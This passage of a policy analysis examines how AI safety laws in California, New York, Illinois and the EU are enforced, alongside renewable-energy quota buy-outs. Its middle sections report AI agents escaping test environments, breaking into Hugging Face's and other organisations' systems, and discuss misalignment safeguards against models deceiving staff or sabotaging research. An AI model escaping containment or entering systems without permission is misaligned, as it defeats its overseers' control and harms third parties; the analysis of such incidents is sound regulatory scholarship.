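Defenders of the present laws argue mainly that nobody yet knows which tests best predict whether a model will be dangerous, so a legislature that prescribed today's tests would soon be enforcing the wrong ones. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A similar concern shaped California's SB 53. An early draft delayed audits until 2030 because, as a California Assembly committee explained, the AI auditing industry was still new. The final law requires no audits, and Illinois set its audits to start in 2028.

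Uncertain standards are also an argument against large fines. If a regulator often mistakes honest, compliant developers for violators, large fines fall heavily on them, and Calfee and Craswell's work suggests that some would respond with wasteful precautions. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* made a related objection, that the 2025 bill would have given the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes another opponent, a political group which warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that the Act merely put into law what developers had already promised voluntarily.

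Bores's reply may have reassured companies, but it also describes the limits of the law. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and that the House passed it unanimously. Companies may support a rule because they think it wise, because it binds less careful rivals, or because it requires little of them, and a legislator cannot tell which from their support alone.

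Critics answer that the companies are moving faster than the science that is supposed to guide the rules. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that every major frontier company had had incidents in which models did things they were not supposed to do. Snyder said much of what the public knows about such risks comes from voluntary disclosure or from employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers. After AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to investigate. If disclosure is to come first so that legislators can learn from it, they will not learn much from disclosures this limited.

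The immaturity of AI safety science is a reason to keep detailed test methods out of the statute, and some reason to be cautious about fining a developer whose precautions proved inadequate. It hardly justifies small fines for lying about tests or concealing an incident. A company knows whether it ran a test, whatever scientists later conclude about the test's value, and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith already protects honest mistakes. Wrongful penalties for deception should therefore be rare, so a legislature could multiply the maximum fine for concealment without much risk to careful firms. The state laws instead apply the same low limit to deception, missing paperwork and skipped safety work.

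### Orders to stop a model

None of the three state laws gives an official the express power to withdraw a dangerous model. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and nothing about safety. The specific penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

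The original version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* (2026), let the Attorney General seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) as well as a penalty of up to $30 million. The final penalty section mentions only monetary penalties. All three states preserve remedies under other laws, so an Attorney General could still seek an injunction under a general statute against unlawful business practices, such as the Californian one that nonprofit groups have invoked in a lawsuit against several developers. A court might grant the injunction, but a developer deciding today how carefully to test cannot be sure that it would.

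Article 93 of the AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to request that a provider take measures to comply, mitigate a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply with such a request faces the 3% fine, though losing the European market could cost it far more. The power is less useful for a model that a company uses only internally, or one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

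RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the deployment of a model in the state. DIGIT could also limit the computing a developer uses for training and automated research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. A computing limit has the advantage that officials can state it as a number and check it against a company's machines and electricity use, at least if they know where the machines are. It would also take effect before a dangerous model exists, when a court would have little evidence of danger to examine.

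Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has a different answer to the problem of evidence. Under its blueprint for federal legislation, the government could issue an emergency order immediately, without first proving the danger, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. A mistaken order would interrupt the developer's business for only three days, unless the government chose to defend it before a judge. Because that would do much less harm than a mistaken indefinite ban, officials should be less reluctant to use the power, and developers would have more reason to believe that they might. But New York and Illinois give developers three days just to report an incident. A government with no examiners inside the company and no previous access to the model would have to gather enough evidence to persuade a judge in about as much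 time as the outside researchers had after the Hugging Face break-in.

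## The first attempts to enforce AI safety duties

By early December 2026, no developer had publicly paid a penalty under any of these laws. The first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53 led to no visible action. California sued OpenAI nine months later, but under much older laws. The European Commission was meanwhile preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, although lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers what the companies had done.

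### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. The group considered this a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

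The missing safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table that lists, for each danger level, what the model can do, the harm that could follow, and the safeguards. The row for High cybersecurity capability requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. But the description of harm in that row mentions models getting around OpenAI's controls only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

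The Midas Project read the last column literally, so that any model with High capability needed the safeguards. OpenAI read the columns together and took the safeguards to address a particular risk that arises only when the model is also autonomous. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the condition explicit in future versions.

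The text seems to favour the Midas Project. A separate entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any of the main risk categories, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is autonomous. But OpenAI's reading is plausible, because the heading above the list of safeguards calls them "risk-specific". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, included the word "probably" when summarising the same requirement, ten months before anyone had a reason to take sides. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute, two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity.

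Even OpenAI's reading required a judgement about whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours. The framework's definition of autonomy requires more than persistence, since the model must be able to complete something like a whole cyberattack alone, but the testers' observation makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain. OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways, classing the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking autonomy because the substitute tests had not demonstrated any.

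OpenAI had almost disclosed the shortfall itself, which is unusual for a duty that is hard to measure. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. An Attorney General would have needed few inspectors to bring a case, since the main question was whether the duty applied.

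California's Attorney General told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, no SB 53 action over the model had become public. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, or decided that a penalty of at most $1 million per violation did not justify a long dispute over a table. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

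OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release and published a justification, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it said what it had meant all along, which achieved much the same result without conceding that it had changed anything. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, objected to this in particular. A vague standard can make a firm take too much care when a court decides what the standard means. Here OpenAI wrote the standard and was the first to interpret it, so OpenAI benefited from the vagueness. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks. That would encourage developers to write clearly, but it would also give them another reason to promise less.

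### A second, thinner framework

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. It is now the company's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as a public summary of its safety practices for the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes practices that, according to OpenAI, go beyond what the law requires.

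The new document would make a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but models that OpenAI uses internally only "in some cases". In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that suit the model and its use, whereas the older framework requires safeguards against misalignment to meet a stated standard. OpenAI also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but the company decides what level is acceptable.

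Anthropic had done something similar shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, its legal document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stay in a voluntary policy. Both companies had a respectable reason to separate the two, since state and European laws define risks differently from the companies' own policies, and companies can experiment more in a voluntary policy if mistakes in it are not illegal. But as a result, some of the promises most useful to an enforcer are no longer in the document that the law makes binding. These changes in how developers draft their documents are some of the clearest evidence so far that SB 53 affects what they do.

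More precise promises would help, but companies can dispute those too. xAI, another developer, promised in August 2025 not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could at least notice that the model's score was above it.

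### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Critics soon returned to the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quoted several who thought the models had reached "Critical", the higher danger level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition but conceded that it left room for dispute. OpenAI did not say directly whether the models had reached that level and promised a technical report. The agents had reportedly worked alone for days, which made autonomy much harder to deny than in February. However, these were newer models, and their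 behaviour does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex.

In August, a group of state attorneys general, including the Iowa Attorney General (2026), sent OpenAI a letter accusing it of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena for information in October. The California Department of Justice described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models.

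On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The fullest account of the complaint, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community or many people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

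Neither that account nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* mentions a claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still be used indirectly in the case, because a plaintiff can cite a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

Lawyers who have studied SB 53 give reasons a prosecutor might prefer other laws. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and its accompanying recommendations for California conclude that SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident will often leave out an agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company. They add that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible passed the law's computing threshold, below which the duty to report incidents does not apply. A claim that OpenAI had failed to follow its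 framework would be harder to bring because the new document is loosely worded and its coverage of internal use is limited.

The older laws have none of these thresholds. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* had already noted that the legislature deliberately wrote the Unfair Competition Law in broad terms to catch new kinds of misconduct. Public nuisance law gives the state something close to the general duty to be adequately safe that its frontier law lacks, though such a duty is very vague.

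The misleading-statements claim is easier to judge, since a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its records. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. If the claim succeeds, other developers may improve their oversight or simply stop making assurances.

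#### What the suit could cost

The state has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so the penalty per violation is one four-hundredth of SB 53's maximum. It named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. It also said that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each defendant, the total is

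80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

or about 16 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But the number of violations is open. The 80 incidents are the company's own reports of lost control, and some may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. A court might also count agents, or people who relied on a misleading statement. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack. The last row of the table uses an invented number of people.

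| What counts as one violation | Violations per defendant | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person misled about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, placeholders for parties that the state may identify later, so even the number of defendants could change.

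Counting the company's own reports gives it a reason to monitor less, because a developer that watches its agents closely will record more losses of control than one that hardly looks. At $5,000 for each report, that incentive probably makes no difference. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the same 80 reports would cost $80 million, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep fewer records. LawAI suggests that European regulators could protect companies that report incidents, as aviation regulators do, and that California should require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

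The other remedies could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000 if they delay its research. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state wants an order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. An order that only repeated those words would be as hard to enforce as any other vague duty. But a judge could require specific steps, such as an outside check of every test environment before use, and would then only need to find out whether the check took place. Ignoring the order would put OpenAI in contempt of court.

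California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Unlike a fixed sum per violation, this penalty depends on how much the company gained. But it deters only weakly if the state seldom detects the misconduct. A developer that saves $50 million by testing carelessly and has a 10% chance of having to repay it would repay $5 million on average and keep $45 million. Profits from releasing a model months earlier might be much larger than the savings on testing, but the state would have to trace them to the unsafe tests, which will be difficult for an internal model that OpenAI never sold.

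OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the Attorney General. The existence of the same problem at other companies is a weak defence to a claim of unsafe testing, though it could matter if a court has to decide what precautions are reasonable. The state maintains that OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

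### The European inquiries and the research exemption

A European fine could be much larger, because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, that would be nearly a thousand times $400,000. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026 and, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, received their replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

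Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different view from a Commission official, who said the Commission will not apply the rules during tests, but the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

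That reading would let the Commission act on the incidents that matter most, but it is a poor rule for preventing them. If two developers test dangerous models in equally insecure environments and only one model escapes, only that model's developer comes under the Act, although both took the same risk. The Commission would in effect be penalising accidents, and developers that thought an escape unlikely would have little reason to pay for better containment.

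LawAI describes arguments that depend less on luck. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on two models: an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement could bring the whole episode within its reporting rules. Some legal scholars argue more broadly that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement would wait until its launch. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. None of these arguments clearly covers a model that a developer builds for and uses only within the company, though such a model may be among its most capable.

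The reporting duty also has a gap. The Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

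The duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may therefore also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did in July. The Commission could avoid the question by focusing on any failure that continued after it gained the power to fine, such as an inadequate risk assessment.

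### Signs of deterrence so far

OpenAI changed its testing well before California sued. It said in a statement on 18 August that it had paused some uses of its most advanced models in research immediately after the incident, and that higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The delays very probably cost more than the $400,000 in the calculation above.

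It is hard to tell how much the law contributed to this. An attack on another company alarms customers and staff whatever the law requires, and OpenAI also needed to keep its own systems secure. But by 18 August the Commission had gained its power to fine and several attorneys general had written to the company, so managers may have acted partly to improve their position in a later case. There is no case to compare, because no similar company had such an incident without facing a legal threat.

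SB 53 was already in force in July, and it may still have deterred some carelessness, since nobody knows how carelessly OpenAI would have tested without it. Nobody had yet enforced it, so developers had little basis for estimating the chance of a penalty. The suit gives them a first reason to raise that estimate for accidents that hurt another company, but it is much weaker evidence about penalties for skipped work that harms nobody. OpenAI's own safety report revealed most of the facts in the February dispute, and the July incident had a victim. According to Reuters, AI companies have often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

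*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a law under which government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but can check their claims. California's means of checking have so far been limited, and the governor has now issued an executive order asking officials to recommend changes, including a wider definition of reportable incidents. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report near misses and any case in which a model gets around its controls. It also proposes letting the state demand records and testimony and have outside experts examine the systems involved. With those powers, officials could investigate security gaps in a test environment before an agent used them to attack anyone.

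## Renewable energy quotas: payments and waivers in place of compliance

Compliance with renewable energy quotas can be counted, so these schemes show how buy-out payments and waivers perform when regulators detect nearly every shortfall. If such a scheme still goes wrong, poor inspection is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Certificates and payments in American states

*U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose, 2026), an annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, counted 27 states, plus Washington, D.C., with a renewable portfolio standard, which requires companies that sell electricity to obtain a minimum share of it from sources such as wind and sunlight. A wind farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, about what an American home uses in a month. It can sell the certificate separately from the electricity, which mixes with all the other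 power on the grid. At the end of the year, each supplier multiplies its sales by the quota to find how many certificates it owes, then retires that many so that nobody can use them again. Many states let a supplier make a buy-out payment, called an "alternative compliance payment", for each certificate it lacks.

Massachusetts charges suppliers $40 per missing certificate in its main category in 2026, according to the state Department of Energy Resources' *Notices and Updates* page. Suppose a supplier sells 1 million megawatt-hours and the quota is 30% (an invented figure), so it owes 300,000 certificates. At $25 each, it buys them all for $7.5 million. At $38, it still buys them all, for $11.4 million. At $45, they would cost $13.5 million, so the supplier pays the state $12 million instead and saves $1.5 million. Sellers who want its business therefore cannot charge more than $40.

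When a region is short of certificates, they trade just under the payment rate, as the theory of price ceilings predicts. Barbose found that the price in New England had stayed near $40 over the past year, slightly below the rates in the larger states. In a shortage, the payment rate therefore sets what every wind farm earns from its certificates, as well as what suppliers pay if they fall short. Massachusetts suppliers sold about 45 million megawatt-hours in 2025, so with a 30% quota, each dollar added to the rate would be worth about $13 million a year to certificate owners.

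A payment of $40 can work for renewable energy quotas because suppliers who fall short almost always have to pay it. The register shows every missing certificate, so the incentive to comply is nearly the full $40.

#### Setting the rate

Massachusetts set its rate at $50 in 2003 and raised it with inflation to $71.57 in 2020. It then cut the rate in three steps to $40 in 2023, where it remains. The 44% cut limited what customers could be charged, but an investor who had built a wind farm expecting certificates to sell for up to $70 lost much of that possible income. The state now fixes the rate for its main category by regulation instead of tying it to consumer prices, so its real value falls every year.

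A state can also set its payment rate too low compared with its neighbours' rates. Barbose attributed large shortfalls in Delaware and Maryland to payment rates below those of other states in the region. A wind farm in a regional market can sell its certificates wherever suppliers will pay most, so a state with a low rate collects payments while the certificates are sold in other states. Maryland has a separate solar quota, which reached 6.2% of sales in 2024. The solar payment was only $55 in 2025 and fell to $45 in 2026, and suppliers have missed that quota too.

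Most states have come close to their recent targets, though small shortfalls are common. The large shortfalls in New York and Illinois, unlike Maryland's, arose because developers signed contracts for many projects that they have not finished. The quotas cost customers about 5% of their electricity bills on average, ranging from less than 1% in seven states to more than 10% in four.

#### What a certificate proves

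A complete set of certificates proves that the electricity was generated, but not that the quota caused it to be. American generation from renewable sources other than hydropower grew by 836 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2025, while the state policies required growth of only 332. Texas reached its final target in 2008, seven years early, and wind power there kept growing without pressure from the quota. A supplier can comply fully by buying certificates from a wind farm that would have existed anyway, although the purchase may have changed nothing. Better counting does not prevent this relabelling. Barbose warned that comparing actual growth with required growth is only a rough guide to the policies' effect, because some companies built early to meet later targets and the quotas may have helped the industry grow elsewhere.

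Someone also has to check the facts behind each certificate. In Britain, which has a similar scheme, the energy regulator cancelled 683,691 certificates issued for 2024–25, mostly after generators had submitted wrong data. It also suspended certificates for 12 power stations that burn plant material and whose independent sustainability audits were missing or inadequate. A single certificate covers both how much electricity a shipload of wood pellets produced and whether the pellets came from a well-managed forest, which is much harder to establish.

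### Britain's recycled buy-out money

Britain's Renewables Obligation, which began in 2002, also lets suppliers make a buy-out payment for each missing certificate. The regulator, Ofgem, returns this money to suppliers in proportion to the certificates they handed in. A supplier that hands in a certificate therefore avoids the buy-out payment and receives a share of what other suppliers paid.

Let P be the buy-out price and s the share of the quota that suppliers meet by paying. For every certificate handed in, there are s/(1 − s) missing ones, each of which adds P to the fund. The total value of a certificate to a supplier is therefore

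P + P × s/(1 − s) = P/(1 − s).

A certificate is worth P if suppliers meet the whole quota with certificates, and 2P if they meet only half of it. A supplier that expects a large refund will therefore pay more than P for a certificate, so the buy-out price does not cap certificate prices in Britain, although it does in Massachusetts.

The figures for 2024–25 in Ofgem's *Renewables Obligation (RO) Annual Report* (2026) fit this formula closely. The buy-out price was £64.73, and suppliers met 88.56% of the quota with certificates, so the formula gives £73.09. The actual value was £72.77, because two suppliers left part of their bills unpaid and the authorities kept about £10.5 million for running costs. Suppliers paid in £862 million, and Ofgem returned £851.5 million, or £8.04 per certificate.

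Recycling keeps the total cost of the scheme almost constant. If suppliers owe 119.5 million certificates at £64.73 each, the certificates handed in are worth about £7.7 billion in total, however many there are. When generators fall behind the quota, customers pay about the same overall but more for each unit of renewable power. The higher price rewards anyone who builds a new wind farm, but it also means that existing generators earn more when the country misses its target.

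The government sets the quota about 10% above the supply of certificates it expects, because the price could collapse if generators ever produced more than suppliers needed. Some suppliers therefore have to pay, however hard they try to find certificates, so the 11% shortfall doesn't show that suppliers tried to avoid the quota.

#### Suppliers that did not pay

The buy-out failed where a supplier had already spent the money. A British supplier charges its customers for the scheme over a year that starts in April, but does not have to settle until the end of August after that year ends. It could hold some of the money for up to 17 months and use it to cover losses or offer new customers a low price. If it went bankrupt before settling, little was left to collect.

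Many British suppliers failed after gas prices soared in 2021. New Power's *Remaining suppliers hit by £205M bill to cover Renewables Obligation gap* reports that unpaid obligations for one year came to £204.8 million in England and Wales and £13.5 million in Scotland. Twenty-five of the companies that had not paid had lost their licences or were in administration, the British procedure for insolvent firms. The following year, 27 failed suppliers left almost £120 million unpaid, according to Utility Week. One of them, Avro Energy, owed more than £27 million.

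Ofgem collected the missing money from the suppliers that had met their obligations, a process called mutualisation. This protected the value of certificates, but it made careful companies pay for the shortfalls of rivals that might have taken their customers with unsustainably low prices. Mutualisation happened five years in a row. Utility Week's *RO mutualisation avoided for first time since 2017* then reported a year without it.

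The threshold for mutualisation is now much higher than recent shortfalls. Rebel Energy stopped trading in April 2025 and paid nothing towards its 2024–25 obligation. Tomato Energy paid about £2.1 million and stopped trading in November, still owing £13.6 million. The combined shortfall of about £23 million was far below the £79 million threshold for England and Wales alone, so Ofgem did not ask other suppliers to make up the difference. They instead received about 22 pence less per certificate. Ofgem took no enforcement action against the two companies because they were no longer suppliers, but it is claiming the money from their administrators. VoltX Power, which is still trading, missed the deadline but paid soon afterwards and gave £25,000 to a fund for energy customers.

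Ofgem knew exactly how much the suppliers Rebel and Tomato owed, but neither still had the assets to pay, so a higher buy-out price would only have increased the unpaid debt. Collecting the money monthly, or requiring suppliers to keep it in a protected account, limits how much of it can be lost when a supplier fails.

### A quota for fuel that hardly existed

The United States created the Renewable Fuel Standard, a quota for renewable transport fuel, in 2005 and enlarged it two years later. Oil refiners and fuel importers must obtain credits for biofuels such as ethanol, by blending the fuel themselves or buying credits from others. Each credit represents the energy in a gallon of ethanol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides the national quota by expected sales of petrol and diesel, and each refiner applies the resulting percentage to its own output.

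Congress included a separate quota for cellulosic fuel, which comes from the fibrous parts of plants, such as straw and wood. It hoped a guaranteed market would create an industry that barely existed in 2007. The law scheduled the quota to rise from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. Producers made no commercial quantity in 2010 or 2011, and about 20,000 gallons in 2012.

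Congress had foreseen that production might fall short. Every year, EPA must estimate how much cellulosic fuel producers will make in the next one. If the estimate is below the figure in the law, EPA must lower the quota to the estimate. It must also offer refiners "waiver credits" at the higher of

$0.25 or $3.00 − G,

where G is the average wholesale price of a gallon of petrol. Both dollar amounts rise with inflation.

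The waiver credit is a buy-out payment whose price rises as the price of petrol falls. If petrol costs $2.20 a gallon, a credit costs 80 cents (ignoring inflation). A refiner can then buy a gallon of petrol and a credit for $3.00, so it should be willing to pay roughly that much for a gallon of cellulosic fuel. If petrol falls to $1.80, the credit rises to $1.20, and the refiner will still pay about $3.00. The formula protects cellulosic fuel producers from cheap oil, as long as refiners need more of the fuel than they can find.

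A gallon of cellulosic fuel counts towards the cellulosic quota and two broader ones, for "advanced" biofuels and for renewable fuel in general, but a waiver credit counts only towards the cellulosic quota. A refiner that buys a waiver credit must therefore also obtain an ordinary credit for advanced biofuel, so it will pay no more for a cellulosic credit than the combined price of the two.

#### The 2013 ruling

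EPA's early estimates of production were far too high. EPA set the 2012 quota at 8.65 million gallons, less than 2% of what Congress had asked for but more than 400 times what producers made. Refiners had to buy waiver credits for 2011 at $1.13 each because nobody could sell them the fuel. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, challenged the 2012 quota in court.

In *API v. EPA*, decided in January 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the cellulosic quota for 2012. It accepted that EPA could use producers' forecasts and would sometimes be wrong. But EPA had admitted favouring higher numbers to encourage the industry, and the court held that the law required a neutral estimate. The court also objected that the quota put pressure on the wrong companies. Requiring carmakers to improve pollution controls can push them to innovate, but refiners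 were captive customers for cellulosic fuel, with no particular ability to make it.

However, if EPA predicts low production, the prediction comes true, because the quota is low, investors expect little demand and nobody builds plants. EPA set its estimate deliberately high to avoid this, and refiners could buy waiver credits if production fell short. But under that approach, refiners would have paid for EPA's overestimates every year, with no means of raising production to match them. The court's objection applies to any buy-out where the firm that pays cannot do the work itself or get anyone else to do it, because the payment is then simply a tax.

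The gap has narrowed since then, partly because EPA began in 2014 to accept gas from landfills and certain other sources as cellulosic. Such gas now accounts for most of the credits. Congress had wanted 16 billion gallons for 2022, but EPA required 630 million. EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) lowered the 2025 quota to 1.21 billion credits after production again fell short, and set quotas of 1.36 billion for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027.

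### Exemptions for small refineries

The fuel law also contains waivers for individual small refineries, and these have caused much more trouble. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, even if it belongs to a multinational company. Congress exempted all small refineries until 2011. Since then, any refinery that received this exemption has been able to ask EPA to extend it because of "disproportionate economic hardship", a phrase the law does not define.

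EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) recounts how the meaning of this phrase has changed. In 2009 the Department of Energy concluded that no small refinery would suffer such hardship, because all could buy credits in a competitive market. Congress told the department to study the question again and consult the refineries. The second study, in 2011, scored each refinery on whether the quota affected it more than others and whether the quota threatened its viability. The study found hardship at 14 refineries that passed the threshold on both scores. EPA and the department continued to use these scores, but officials, Congress and the courts have repeatedly changed their consequences.

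| Period | How EPA decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | High scores needed for both unequal impact and threatened viability | 24 refineries exempted for that year |
| Late 2010s | One high score enough; full exemption even where the Energy Department's finding supported half | Many exemptions without any sign of threatened viability |
| 2022 | Refineries recover the cost from customers, so none suffers hardship | 105 petitions denied |
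| August 2025 | Scores used again; half exemptions allowed | 140 of 175 petitions granted |
| 31 August 2026 | Same approach as in 2025 | 29 of 34 petitions granted |

The August 2025 decisions covered nine years of petitions. Growth Energy (2026), a trade group for ethanol producers, counts 63 full and 77 half exemptions among the 140 grants. At the end of August 2026, EPA granted 18 full and 11 half exemptions for 2025. Together these excused refineries from 1.76 billion credits, about 7% of the total renewable fuel requirement for 2026.

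#### Hardship is hard to measure

An official can easily count a refinery's missing credits, but whether having to buy them causes hardship depends on who ultimately pays. EPA has argued since 2015 that refiners add the cost of credits to the price of petrol and diesel. A refiner that blends ethanol itself gets the credit with the fuel, but has to sell the blend at a lower price because its competitors do the same. On this view, blending gives no advantage over buying credits, and both kinds of refiner recover the cost from drivers.

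EPA relied on this argument to deny every pending petition in 2022. The appeals court in Washington overturned the denials in 2024 because the evidence did not show that each refinery recovered its costs in full. The argument also depended on refineries buying credits steadily through the year, which the law does not require. A refinery that waits to buy may have to pay much more for a credit than it added to its fuel price months earlier.

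EPA still thinks refiners generally recover the cost of compliance at the national level and in competitive markets. But it lacks the daily local prices, from each refinery and all its competitors, needed to tell whether a particular refinery does. It relies instead on the Energy Department's score, which measures viability as if the refinery recovered none of the cost. EPA concedes that this probably overstates the cost of compliance.

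If EPA is right about national markets, many exemptions are windfalls, because an exempt refinery can sell petrol at the same price as its competitors, and that price includes the cost of credits it no longer needs. At late August 2026 prices, the exempted credits were worth between $3.1 billion and $3.6 billion, an average of more than $100 million per exempt refinery. But an exemption could keep a struggling plant open if EPA is wrong about that plant's local market. Outsiders cannot easily tell which exemptions are windfalls, because EPA has not published its reasoning about individual refineries, which have claimed that the information is confidential.

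#### Who bears the exempted volume

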